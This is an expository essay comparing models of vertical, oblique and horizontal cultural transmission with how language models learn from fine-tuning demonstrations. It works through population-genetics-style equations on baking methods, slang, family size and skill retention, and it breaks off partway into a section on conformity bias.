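# Vertical, oblique and horizontal cultural transmission as models of how language models learn from curated demonstrations

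## What are the modes of cultural transmission, and what is training on demonstrations?

Cultural transmission is the passing of behaviours, beliefs, skills and values from one person to another through learning rather than genes. Researchers in cultural evolution, the field that studies how learned things spread and change in populations, classify it by whom people learn from. In vertical transmission people learn from their parents, in oblique transmission from other members of the older generation, such as teachers, and in horizontal transmission from members of their own generation. Researchers usually expect what people learn from parents to change slowly and resist replacement, and what they learn from peers to be replaced quickly.

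Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also learn from people, though by a very different process. In one part of training, hired contractors write example answers and the model learns to reproduce them. This somewhat resembles both schooling and upbringing, so we can ask whether the expectations about parents and peers also apply to models. Asking this precisely requires some terms from both fields.

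### Traits and cultural parents

A cultural trait is a behaviour, belief, skill or value that someone acquires by learning from others. In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), one of the field's founding works, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman deliberately defined the term broadly, to include anything that people learn by imprinting, conditioning, observation, imitation or direct teaching. Languages, food taboos and ways of tying a knot are cultural traits, but eye colour is not, nor is a trick that someone works out entirely alone. According to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, the definition was also useful to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman because it let them apply the mathematics of population genetics to culture.

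Suppose Ana learns to make bread by leaving the dough to rise overnight in a cool kitchen. Transmission is vertical if she learns the method from her father, oblique if she learns it from a retired baker who teaches a class at the community centre, and horizontal if she learns it from a flatmate her own age. She acquires the same trait in each case, but from a different cultural parent, which means anyone from whom a learner acquires a given trait, whether or not the two are related. Ana gets all her genes from two biological parents, but she can have a different set of cultural parents for each thing she knows, perhaps her father for bread, a priest for much of her religion and a girl at school for her slang.

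Modes of transmission also differ in how many people teach and how many learn. The retired baker teaches twenty people at once, an example of one-to-many transmission, where a single teacher, leader or broadcaster passes a trait to many learners. If Ana lived in a village where every adult baked overnight and commented on anyone who didn't, she would learn through concerted, or many-to-one, transmission, in which many members of a group press the same trait on one learner. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) follows Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in counting both as oblique. It associates one-to-many transmission with rapid change and concerted transmission with uniformity and lasting tradition. Knowing that a trait came from the older generation is therefore not enough to predict how fast it will change.

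The names come from epidemiology, according to *Vertical and horizontal transmission*, a tutorial chapter on simulating the modes. Epidemiologists call the spread of an infection vertical when it passes from a mother to her baby and horizontal when it passes between classmates. Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino (2002), in *Semes and Genes in Africa*, also use a disease model for learning outside the family, in which a person is more likely to adopt a trait the more often they meet its carriers.

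*Vertical and horizontal cultural transmission* points out that simple models replace each generation all at once, whereas real generations overlap, which blurs the line between oblique and horizontal learning. A colleague twelve years older than Ana could count as either a teacher or a peer. Studies also define the categories differently. Hewlett and colleagues include oblique and one-to-many learning in horizontal transmission. According to *Context congruence*, many other studies include oblique learning in vertical transmission, grouping parents with experts and separating both from peers. The evening baking class would then be horizontal in one paper and vertical in another, and a claim that vertically transmitted traits last would mean something different in each. Keeping the three modes separate, as Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman did, avoids this confusion and matters most when classifying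 anyone who resembles a teacher.

### Where the theory came from

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman were geneticists at Stanford. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), a history Feldman co-wrote, traces their work on cultural transmission to public claims that genes determine intelligence and other behaviour. To answer such claims, the two needed a way to calculate how much of the similarity between relatives could come from learning.

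Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman published two models in 1973. In *Models for cultural inheritance. I. Group mean and within group variation*, each newcomer takes after one parent and, to some degree, the group as a whole, and the model tracks the average and spread of a trait over time. The spread depends on the balance between parent and group influence and, in more elaborate versions, on the number of cultural parents. Their other 1973 paper replaced the group with randomly chosen adoptive parents and included genes, to separate what families pass on genetically from what they teach. Their 1981 book covers the modes at length, and its equations give reasons to expect transmission from parents to slow cultural change.

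Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, a human ecologist, began publishing on the subject in 1978 and published *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* in 1985. Fogarty and colleagues credit them with adding psychology to the field. Learners rarely copy at random because they have transmission biases, which are systematic tendencies to copy some traits or people rather than others. For example, Ana may imitate whichever friend bakes the best loaf, or she may do whatever most people on her street do, and these two habits lead to different baking practices on the street.

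### How developers make an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example responses, called demonstrations. In preference or reinforcement training, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system that often draws on human judgements rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

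A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It knows a great deal but is awkward to use, because it has learned to continue text such as web pages, not to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned a base model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and ScaleAI to write demonstrations, and the dataset for supervised fine-tuning contained about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked answers that models had written, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the second model scored highly. Developers have since elaborated this recipe, and models as well as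 people can now write demonstrations, but it is easiest to see what each stage does in this early version.

Ouyang and colleagues include "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" among their sample prompts. A base model might well continue with another request of the same kind, as if the prompt were the first line of a worksheet. A contractor could write a demonstration like this invented one: "Shadow a colleague in another team for a day. Hand over the task you dread most for a month. Teach a beginner something you do well. Ask for one project of your own choosing. Take the holiday you keep postponing."

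Training on this pair works word by word, or more exactly token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point in the demonstration the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstration. The quantity that supervised fine-tuning tries to make small, the loss, is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

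Suppose the model gives "beginner" a probability of 0.02 after "Teach a". That token adds about 3.9 to the loss. The training step then adjusts each of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This might raise the probability of "beginner" to 0.03, which would reduce its contribution to the loss to about 3.5. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so the other tokens become less likely overall. The developer repeats this over every token of every demonstration, usually more than once. Ouyang and colleagues went through their set sixteen times.

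The model is not given an explanation of why an answer is good. The contractors had an onboarding process, detailed written instructions and a chat room where they could ask the researchers questions, but the model received only the finished text in this stage. Ana's father can tell her that the cool kitchen slows the yeast down, while a model in supervised fine-tuning is like a learner who is given only the loaf.

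The model still learns more than the particular answer it was shown. The same weights produce the answer to every prompt, so training on five short practical suggestions about careers also slightly changes how the model responds to requests about holidays or tax. Over thousands of demonstrations, these changes add up to habits, such as answering a request instead of continuing it, keeping to the number of items the user asked for, or adopting a certain tone. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of their dataset was English. That model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so this result can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone. Habits like these meet the definition of a cultural trait, since the model acquired them by learning from others, and the people who wrote the demonstrations are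 among the model's cultural parents. It is much less clear whether those people are more like Ana's father, the retired baker or the flatmate.

### Slow change and resistance to replacement

In Stanford News Service's *Q&A with Stanford’s Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Feldman describes learning from parents as "very conservative in terms of rates of change", and gives religious attitudes and political preferences as examples. His examples of learning from peers are tastes in literature, entertainment, food and clothing. Hewlett and colleagues likewise describe culture change as slow under vertical transmission and potentially rapid under horizontal transmission. Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982) make a stronger claim in *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission*, writing that transmission within the family guarantees high evolutionary stability.

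These claims are all about populations. Tamariz and colleagues add one about individuals, that parental influence has a lasting impact throughout life. The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse because "stable" can describe both a custom that a country keeps for centuries and a conviction that one woman keeps until she dies. The prediction of slow change concerns population turnover, which is how fast the share of a population that holds a trait changes. The prediction of resistance to replacement concerns retention, which is how long a single learner keeps a trait when later learning conflicts with it.

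A trait's share of a population can fall although nobody gives the trait up, or hold steady while people keep dropping it. In a hypothetical town, 900 of the 1,000 home bakers leave their dough overnight. Every ten years a quarter of the bakers die, and the same number of young people replace them, all of whom learn a quick one-hour method from their friends. The older bakers see the quick method all around them but keep their own. The share of overnight bakers falls from 90% to about 68% after ten years, 51% after twenty and 38% after thirty. Fast turnover causes the entire decline, while retention is perfect because no baker gives up a method.

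In the next town, 900 of 1,000 people also bake overnight, but each year 90 of them switch to the quick method and 90 quick bakers switch to baking overnight. The number of overnight bakers stays at 900, so turnover is zero, even though a tenth of the overnight bakers and nine-tenths of the quick ones switch within the year.

Measuring turnover therefore requires two surveys of a population, which need not include the same people, while measuring retention requires following the same learner before and after exposure to something else. Feldman's remarks on China illustrate what surveys alone can show. The number of children people wanted fell from about three to two or fewer in roughly a generation, while the wish for a son hardly changed, so turnover was rapid in one trait and slow in the other. These changes don't show whether individual parents changed their minds about family size or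 younger people with different wishes replaced them.

To test retention in a language model, a developer fine-tunes it on demonstrations, checks that it has picked up the habit, trains it further on something else and checks again. Practitioners call it wash-out if the habit has faded even though the later training did not target it. The later training may also include a way to preserve what the model learned earlier. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty during reinforcement learning for drifting away from the supervised fine-tuned model, so the survival of a habit would reflect that penalty as well as how firmly the demonstrations had fixed it.

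To measure turnover, we have to count across many models. For example, we could count how many of the assistants in use this year end their answers with an offer of further help, and how many do so next year. A developer normally doesn't change a model's weights after release, so the model keeps its habits for as long as anyone runs it. The share of assistants with a given habit can still fall sharply within months, as developers retire old models and release successors that learned from different demonstrations.

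## Why should traits learned from parents change more slowly than traits learned from peers?

A child has two parents but may have many friends, so a new habit has more ways to reach the child through friends. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman put this idea into equations in their 1981 book, and *Model 6*, a tutorial on simulating vertical and horizontal transmission, explains a simplified version. The equations describe population turnover, not retention, and show that the number of people a child can learn from only partly explains why traits learned from parents change more slowly.

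### Learning from two parents

In the home baker example, let $p$ be the share of adults who use the quick one-hour method, A, rather than the overnight method, B. Each child has two parents, drawn at random from the adults, and learns one method from them. If both parents use the same method, the child does too. If they differ, the child's choice depends on $s$, the extra appeal of the quick method. At $s = 0$ the child is equally likely to pick either method, and at $s = 1$ the child always picks A.

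| Mother | Father | Child's chance of adopting A | Share of couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $1$ | $p^2$ |
| A | B | $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2}$ | $p(1-p)$ |
| B | A | $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2}$ | $p(1-p)$ |
| B | B | $0$ | $(1-p)^2$ |

To find the share of children who use A, written $p'$, multiply each chance by the share of couples it applies to and add the results:

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2}\right) = p^2 + p(1-p) + s\,p(1-p) = p + s\,p(1-p).$$

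All of the change comes from mixed couples, since only their children have a choice. Suppose 1% of adults use the quick method and $s = 0.1$. About 2% of couples are then mixed, and their children adopt the quick method 55% of the time instead of 50%. This raises its overall share from 1% to about 1.1%. If the same bias holds in every generation, more than half the population uses the quick method after 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

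Change is slower still if people marry others like themselves. Let a fraction $a$ of couples always share a method while the rest pair at random. Each type of mixed couple then makes up only $p(1-p)(1-a)$ of the total, and the equation becomes

$$p' = p + s(1-a)\,p(1-p).$$

The quick method takes nearly 80 generations to reach half the population when $a = 0.4$. When $a = 1$ there are no mixed couples, so its share never changes, however appealing the method is.

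If $s = 0$, the equation reduces to $p' = p$, so learning from parents leaves the trait's share unchanged on average. In a real town the share would still drift a little because some parents happen to have more children than others.

The 1 and the 0 in the table are also assumptions. *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission* (Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza, 1976) models a skill that children learn from one "teaching parent", whose lessons sometimes fail. If children can't learn the skill any other way, it lasts only if skilled people survive well enough to make up for the failed lessons. When one lesson in five fails, skilled people have to survive at more than 1.25 times the rate of unskilled people. Vertical transmission therefore conserves a trait only to the extent that parents manage to teach it.

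### Learning from five friends

*Model 6* then adds a second stage of learning. After learning from their parents, the children each observe $n$ others of their own generation, chosen at random. A child who already uses A keeps it. A child who uses B switches to A with probability $s$, provided that at least one of the $n$ uses A. The chance that none of them does is $(1-p')^n$, so the share after this stage, written $p''$, is

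$$p'' = p' + (1-p')\,s\,\bigl(1-(1-p')^n\bigr).$$

If parents have no bias, $p' = p$ and only friends change the share. If the share again starts at 1%, with $s = 0.1$ and five friends per child, about 4.9% of children have at least one friend who uses the quick method, and a tenth of those who don't already use it switch. The share rises to almost 1.5% in a single generation, nearly five times the gain through biased parents. It passes half after 14 generations, when biased parents alone would have brought it to less than 4%.

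| Generations | Share using A, two biased parents | Share using A, five friends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 28% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 73% |
| 30 | 15% | 91% |
| 40 | 32% | 97% |
| 50 | 56% | 99% |

Having more friends matters most while the trait is rare. When 1% of people use A, a child with five friends is almost five times as likely to know a user as a child with one. When half of people use A, the child with five friends is only about twice as likely, since even one friend would be a user half the time.

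With a single friend, $1-(1-p')^1$ is $p'$, so the equation becomes $p'' = p' + s\,p'(1-p')$, which has the same form as the parental equation. One randomly chosen friend therefore changes the population at the same rate as two randomly chosen parents, if the bias is the same.

In *Vertical and horizontal transmission*, the other tutorial, the two routes match at two friends instead of one because the tutorials measure bias differently. That tutorial gives a child of mixed parents a 60% chance of adopting A, which corresponds to $s = 0.2$. Individuals also have a separate 10% chance of switching for each friend who uses A, so two such friends have about the same effect as the parents.

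Treating each friend as a separate chance to switch also matters later on. Once all five friends of each remaining overnight baker use the quick method, about 41% of those bakers switch in each generation, compared with 10% under the rule in *Model 6*. The tutorials agree that the method spreads faster through friends than through parents, but how much faster depends on whether hearing about it from five people is more persuasive than hearing about it from one.

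Copying parents and copying peers both produce an S-shaped curve. The trait spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt it. Henrich (2001) found that a mixture of individual learning and biased copying gives this shape only when biased copying is the main force. An S-shaped curve in historical records is therefore a sign of biased copying, but it doesn't show whether people copied their parents or their peers.

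### What the speed depends on

These equations don't include the ages of the people the child copies. Replacing Ana's five friends with five retired bakers from her parents' generation gives the same result, because unbiased parental learning leaves the children with the same share of quick bakers as the adults. Age matters only if older people's habits are out of date. When a method is spreading, fewer grandparents than parents will use it, so children who learn from grandparents are sampling an earlier stage of the change. *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman expected societies to be more conservative and more uniform when elders are important in addition to parents.

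Friends can also teach more than once per generation, while the parental equation advances only when new children are born. *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission* (Seki and Ihara, 2012) uses a model in which each step can represent either a person dying and a newborn learning someone else's variant, or a living person switching variants. The mathematics is identical, but people can change their minds many times in a lifetime. If each person in Ana's generation and later ones consulted one friend a year for ten years before having children, the 48 rounds that take A past half would fit into five generations.

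Five friends give Ana five separate chances to learn something new only if they don't all know the same things. Her brothers and sisters are in her own generation, so learning from them counts as horizontal, but they grew up in the same home and mostly know what her parents know. Asking all of them is much like asking one person repeatedly. Hewlett and colleagues make this argument about hunter-gatherers, suggesting that learning from relatives of any age may keep a culture much as it is, and that new things are more likely to arrive through people outside the family.

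Peer learning also needs a bias to spread traits faster than learning from parents does. If each child copied the method of one randomly chosen friend, as many would switch from A to B as from B to A, and the share using each method would stay the same on average, just as it does with unbiased parents. In *Model 6*, having more friends speeds the spread of A because one friend who uses A is enough to start a switch, even if four others use B. Having more friends would slow the switch for someone who copied the majority.

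The model's growth from 1% to 1.5% to 2.2% also depends on parents, because children who picked up the quick method from friends later teach it to their own children. *Context congruence* reports evidence that people tend to pass on to novices what they learned from experts, and to peers what they learned from peers. It concludes that people might teach their children what their own parents taught them, even after changing their own habits. If everyone did this, each new generation would leave home with the quick method at 1%, friends would raise it to 1.5%, and the next generation would start at 1% again. In practice people presumably do some of both, which would put the result somewhere between no growth across generations and the 14 generations.

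Finally, nobody in *Model 6* ever gives up A. The tutorial justifies this by supposing that people who have tried A know it is better, but it acknowledges that the rule might seem to favour horizontal learning unfairly and invites readers to change it. The assumption is reasonable for a better tool but less so for slang or a fashion, which people may drop as easily as they take it up. The model also can't predict how long a person keeps a trait, because it assumes that users of A keep it for life.

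### When parents and friends disagree

Parents and friends sometimes favour different traits. *Model 6* uses the example of smoking (trait A). Parents discourage it, so their bias is negative, while friends encourage it. Here the parental bias is $s_v = -0.2$, the bias among friends is $s_h = 0.1$, $a = 0.1$ and $n = 5$.

Neither side wins. The share of smokers settles at about 61%, and it does so even if smoking starts out rare. At that point parental influence lowers the share by 4.3 percentage points in each generation, from 60.6% to 56.3%, and friends then raise it by the same amount. If $n$ is large, the resting point is approximately

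$$p^* = \frac{s_h}{(1-a)(1-s_h)\,|s_v|} = \frac{0.1}{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.617.$$

The formula gives a slightly high value here because it assumes that every child has at least one friend who smokes, but a few children with five friends have none who do.

Even after the share of smokers stops changing, roughly a tenth of the children who learned at home not to smoke start smoking among friends. The opposing pressures keep both traits in the population, whereas a bias in one direction would eventually eliminate one of them.

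Parents' bias against smoking can keep the habit from spreading to everyone through their children's friends only if it exceeds $s_h/(1-s_h)$, about 0.11 in this example, after the reduction for like-minded couples. Marriages between like-minded people reduce the effect of the bias because parents can exert it only when their own habits differ.

### Teachers can be the fastest or the slowest route

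Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza's 1986 classification added one-to-many and concerted transmission, which involve more people than the two parents or handful of friends considered so far. *Distribution and Transmission of Medicinal Plant Knowledge in the Andean Highlands* (Mathez-Stiefel and Vandebroek, 2011) summarises what the classification predicts about speed and about variation within a group, and the table below follows it in those two columns. In the other two columns, the entries for concerted transmission follow Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, and the rest are inferred from how each mode works.

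| Mode | Speed of change | Variation within a group | Acceptance of innovation | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | Slow | High | Slow, as it has to pass down family by family | High if groups seldom intermarry |
| Between peers | Can be rapid | Can be high | Easy if contact is frequent | Falls as groups mix |
| One-to-many | Most rapid | Low | Easy once the teacher adopts it | High if each group has its own teacher |
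| Concerted (many-to-one) | Slowest, most conservative | Very low | Difficult | High |

Traits change slowly under both parental learning and concerted transmission, but parental learning can preserve differences between families, while concerted transmission makes a population uniform. A town where everyone learned to bake at home can contain dozens of methods, one for each family, whereas a town where all the older bakers teach the same method has only one.

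The table has no separate row for oblique transmission, and teachers appear in both the fastest and the slowest rows. How fast a trait changes depends on how many teachers each learner has and whether those teachers agree. A television baker who changes her recipe can change how a million people bake within a week. A guild whose masters all insist on the same method can preserve it for centuries, because every master will correct an apprentice who tries something else.

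Suppose 1% of the population uses the quick method and each learner again learns from five people. Under the rule for friends, where one user out of five is enough, 4.9% of learners get a chance to pick it up. If the five are instead elders who all teach the majority's method, a learner encounters the quick method only if at least three of them use it, which happens to about one learner in 100,000. The method would almost disappear in a single generation, and it could spread only if it first reached more than half of the elders.

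Concerted transmission can happen without formal lessons. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues give the examples of adolescent initiation ceremonies and the public mockery that Hadza children in Tanzania face if they don't share. They distinguish concerted transmission, in which the group decides what the learner should know, from conformity, in which the learner chooses to copy whatever is common. Both processes make a group more uniform and slower to change.

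The claim that one-to-many transmission is the fastest mode needs some qualification. It is true that a trait spreads quickly once the teacher has it. But researchers also want to know how often new traits replace old ones over the long run, and here a single teacher can be a bottleneck. In 2011 Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman defined the rate of cultural change as

$$R = N u \pi_1,$$

where $N$ is the size of the population, $u$ is how often each person invents something, and $\pi_1$ is the chance that one person's invention eventually reaches everyone. They found that having a single teacher made no difference to this rate, provided that the new variants were no better or worse than the old ones and the teacher was no more inventive than anyone else.

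In Seki and Ihara's version of the model, with a population of 25, an invention by the teacher has a 1 in 2 chance of taking over. It can fail because the teacher may die or change variant first and leave the position to someone who uses the old one. An invention by anyone else has only a 1 in 48 chance, since its inventor has to become the teacher before others will copy it. But the teacher makes only 1 in 25 inventions, so the average chance across all inventions is 1 in 25, the same as if people copied one another at random.

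The result changes when some inventions are easier to keep up than others. For this case, Seki and Ihara calculated how likely the average invention was to spread to everyone in a population of 25. When inventions tended to be easier to keep up than existing practice, the chance was 22.5% with one-to-one copying but 5.7% with a single teacher. When they tended to be harder, it was about 2.4% with one-to-one copying and 2.9% with a teacher. Seki and Ihara suggest that a single teacher could therefore help a society accumulate difficult refinements, such as elaborate decoration on a tool, which people left to themselves would tend to give up.

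These results come from a model with a small population and one teacher at a time. Hewlett and colleagues' 2002 paper on African societies notes that one-to-many transmission was rare in the past but is common today. Modern audiences also have many broadcasters to choose from, which makes the bottleneck less severe. Still, "most rapid" is best understood as describing how quickly people adopt what their teacher already does.

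### Why Italian families became smaller

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman used a fall in Italian birth rates to show what learning from people other than parents can explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, the average number of children per Italian woman fell from about five to about two in the nineteenth century. Natural selection on genes is an implausible explanation, because the women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. A few well-nourished children do sometimes leave more grandchildren than many weak ones, but it is hard to believe that having only two produced the most grandchildren.

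Learning only from parents would have pushed family size in the other direction. If daughters always copied their mothers' family size, and half of women had two children while the other half had five, the next generation would have two daughters from small families for every five from large ones. The share of women who want small families would fall from 50% to 29%, and then to 14% a generation later. A preference for small families dies out if daughters can learn it only from their mothers, because women with small families have fewer daughters to teach.

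The preference must therefore have reached women from outside their own family. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman argued that women learned it from peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. But they also showed that, even then, large families would have stayed the norm if women had simply adopted the most common family size around them. Small families could become common only if women were ready to copy them while they were still rare.

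The equation for learning from friends gives a rough idea of how ready women would have had to be to copy friends with small families. When small families are rare, the difference in births cuts their share to about two-fifths of its previous level in each generation. To make up the loss, learning from friends has to multiply the share by more than 2.5. With five friends, it multiplies a small share by about $1 + 5s$, so $s$ must be greater than 0.3. A woman with one friend who had a small family would therefore need almost a one in three chance of following her example. That is three times the bias in the baking example, but it isn't outlandish for a choice that affects a woman's health, work and money.

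The argument makes a strong case against the idea that women learned family size only from their mothers, but it is weaker evidence that they learned it from one another. Many couples might have decided to have fewer children without copying anyone, for example because fewer children were dying or because raising a child had become more expensive. Hewlett and colleagues' 2002 paper treats such individual trial and error as a separate source of cultural change. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know whether women in similar circumstances had fewer children when more of their neighbours had small families, and the national average doesn't show this.

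## When does a learned trait resist being replaced?

A family tradition can end because the children never manage to learn it, or because they learn it and later give it up for something else. The equations for the speed of change leave out both possibilities. In them, the children of two quick bakers always learn the quick method, and nobody who uses it ever stops. If copying can fail and people can change their minds, learning a trait from a parent does much less to protect it.

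### A single parental line

Suppose a share $x$ of adults can bake bread and the rest can't. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, give each child one cultural parent, picked at random from the adults. The child learns the skill only if that adult has it, which has probability $x$, and if the lesson works, which has probability $p$. The share of bakers in the next generation is therefore $px$, and after $t$ generations it is

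$$x_t = x_0\,p^t.$$

If nine lessons in ten succeed, $p = 0.9$, and after ten generations the skill falls to about 35% of its starting share, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. It eventually dies out even though every baker in this model keeps it for life.

A second lesson from the same adult cuts the loss per generation from 10% to 1%, because both lessons fail only one time in a hundred. But a child whose only teacher can't bake still learns nothing, however many lessons there are, and the share of people who can bake keeps falling.

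If the two lessons come from two different adults, the child fails to learn only when both attempts fail, so

$$x' = 1-(1-px)^2 = 2px - p^2x^2.$$

The share stops changing when $x' = x$. Dividing both sides by $x$ gives

$$x^* = \frac{2p-1}{p^2} = \frac{0.8}{0.81} \approx 0.988.$$

| Generations | One adult, one lesson | One adult, two lessons | Two adults, one lesson each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
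| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 99% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 37% | 99% |

With two cultural parents, the skill can also recover. If only 1% of adults can bake, the skill reaches more than half the population in eight generations, even if nobody finds it especially appealing. Unbiased copying doesn't change the shares of two competing baking methods, but someone who can't bake has no rival method to pass on, so a child with one skilled and one unskilled teacher learns from the skilled one.

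If each person learns from $n$ cultural parents and each lesson succeeds with probability $p$, the number of people with a rare skill multiplies by about $pn$ each generation, so the skill survives only if $pn$ is greater than 1. With two cultural parents, more than half of lessons have to succeed. With ten, a success rate of 23% is enough to keep the skill in 90% of the population. Enquist and colleagues found that near this threshold, a small improvement in copying could turn a short-lived trait into a practically permanent one.

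A mother and father can count as two cultural parents, so the result doesn't apply to all learning from parents. It applies most directly to crafts that pass from father to son or mother to daughter. Having two parents is also closer to having one when people marry others with the same skills. If nine in ten couples matched in whether they could bake and the rest paired at random, the share of people who can bake would settle at about 88%, compared with 99% if all couples paired at random.

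Better survival among skilled people could make up for failed lessons, as in Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza's model of the teaching parent, but Enquist and colleagues calculate that the effect would have to be very strong. At $p = 0.9$, a skill that only one parent teaches stays at 90% of the population only if having it lengthens a person's time as a potential teacher by 111%. If people could instead work the skill out alone, 47% of those who failed to learn it socially would have to do so to keep it at 90%, and a skill that easy to discover would hardly need parents to preserve it.

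This depends on how accurately people copy. Enquist and colleagues think success rates as high as 0.9 are rare, and point out that even birdsong, where young birds often learn from several tutors, has an error rate of 15–25% per generation. Claidière and Sperber (2009), in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, argue from chains of learners in chimpanzees and other animals that imitation can spread a behaviour but isn't faithful enough to keep it stable.

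Long human apprenticeships may be an exception, since a learner who practises for years under supervision could copy a skill almost perfectly. Crafts that seem to run in one family often have other teachers. A 1984 study cited by Enquist and colleagues found that Maya sons learned hunting from their fathers in 64% of cases, from other relatives in 13% and from non-relatives in 23%. A boy whose father was a poor teacher could still learn from an uncle or a neighbour.

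### Traits that people can drop

People receive their genes once, but they can drop a piece of culture and take it up again later. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009), in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, modeled this difference by giving each cultural variant a diffusion potential, which is how readily people adopt it, and a retention potential, which is how likely they are to keep it. A variant can become common because many people take it up or because few people drop it.

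A made-up example shows how catchiness and looseness interact. Each pupil at a school says either "grand" or "wicked" to mean "excellent". When a pupil hears the other word, her chance of switching to it is its catchiness multiplied by the looseness of her own word. "Wicked" has a catchiness of 0.9 and a looseness of 0.9, while "grand" has a catchiness of 0.2 and a looseness of 0.1. A pupil who says "grand" and hears "wicked" switches 9% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.1$), while a pupil who says "wicked" and hears "grand" switches 18% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.9$). "Grand" gradually takes over, even though "wicked" is catchier.

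How quickly a trait first spreads doesn't show how well it will resist replacement. A slang word like "wicked" could spread quickly through a school where the existing words are less catchy and just as easily dropped, then vanish when a catchier one arrives. Strimling and colleagues' model likewise allows traits that spread and disappear quickly.

The same rule shows how long a parent's influence lasts. Suppose that half the people a pupil talks to always say each word. Pupils start with their parents' word, so at first all the children of "grand" families say "grand" and none of the children of "wicked" families do, a gap of 100 percentage points. With each conversation, 4.5% of the "grand" speakers and 9% of the "wicked" speakers switch, so the gap shrinks by 13.5%. It is 23 points after ten conversations and about one point after thirty. If both words instead had a catchiness of 0.2 and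 a looseness of 0.01, the gap would still be 94 points after thirty conversations. The parents taught in the same way in both cases, but their influence lasted only when the words were hard to replace.

Strimling and colleagues find more generally that when people have many opportunities to learn, a single success index for each trait, comparable to biological fitness, predicts which traits win in the long run, whether transmission is vertical, oblique or horizontal. When people have few opportunities, such an index may be logically impossible. The mode of transmission could therefore matter more for things people learn once or twice in a lifetime, such as a first language, than for things they reconsider every week.

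Feldman contrasts religious attitudes, which people learn from parents, with tastes in clothes, which they learn from peers. But the two also differ in how easily people drop them, which complicates the comparison. Someone who changes religion can lose friends, a marriage or a sense of who they are, while someone who changes coats only has to pay for the new one. Religion might be just as durable if people learned it from schoolteachers at the same age.

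People tend to hold on to what they already do, whoever taught them. In laboratory studies of cultural evolution, small groups make things like paper planes or arrowheads, and can copy someone else, invent something new or repeat their own earlier version. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* reports that the most common response is to repeat the earlier version, and that researchers have struggled to explain why. Laboratory sessions are short, so these studies are weak evidence about childhood learning, but they suggest that an existing habit has an advantage over a new one.

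Early learning may also affect what people accept later. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, treats culture as a system of interdependent beliefs and practices, and models learners as filtering new information based on what they have already learned. A belief that fits with many others is then hard to replace, though the whole system can change rapidly after a long period of stability. This would make parents' lessons durable because parents usually teach first, and a grandmother or nursery teacher who taught the child first would have the same advantage.

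### Judging the trait, the person or the crowd

How a newer trait spreads depends on how learners choose what to copy. Most work on these transmission biases starts from Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book. Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012) list the cues that later models have drawn from it, including payoffs, success, credibility and how many people already have a trait. Three of these biases affect retention in different ways.

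Learners can judge the trait itself, which researchers call direct bias. If Ana bakes both kinds of loaf and prefers the one she leaves overnight, she will keep her father's method no matter how many of her friends bake in an hour. If the quick loaf tastes as good to her, she will probably switch. Neither outcome depends on who taught her first. Direct bias has less effect where people can't easily compare results, as with beliefs about the afterlife, which may be another reason such beliefs persist.

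Learners can also copy people who are successful or prestigious. This saves them from testing everything themselves, but it ties a trait to its holders' reputation. If the most admired baker in town changes her method, her admirers change theirs too, even if the method had nothing to do with her success. Enquist and colleagues compared copying one successful person with learning from several people at random, as ways to acquire a skill the learner lacks. With ten lessons that each work half the time, concentrating on one successful person is better only if having the skill makes success more than 512 times as likely. Copying one successful person is therefore usually a poor way to keep a skill in a population.

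Finally, learners can copy the majority. In the strict sense that Boyd and Richerson gave it, conformity means being more likely to adopt a common trait than its share alone would suggest. Suppose each learner observes three people and does what most of them do. The share of the trait then changes to

$$p' = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

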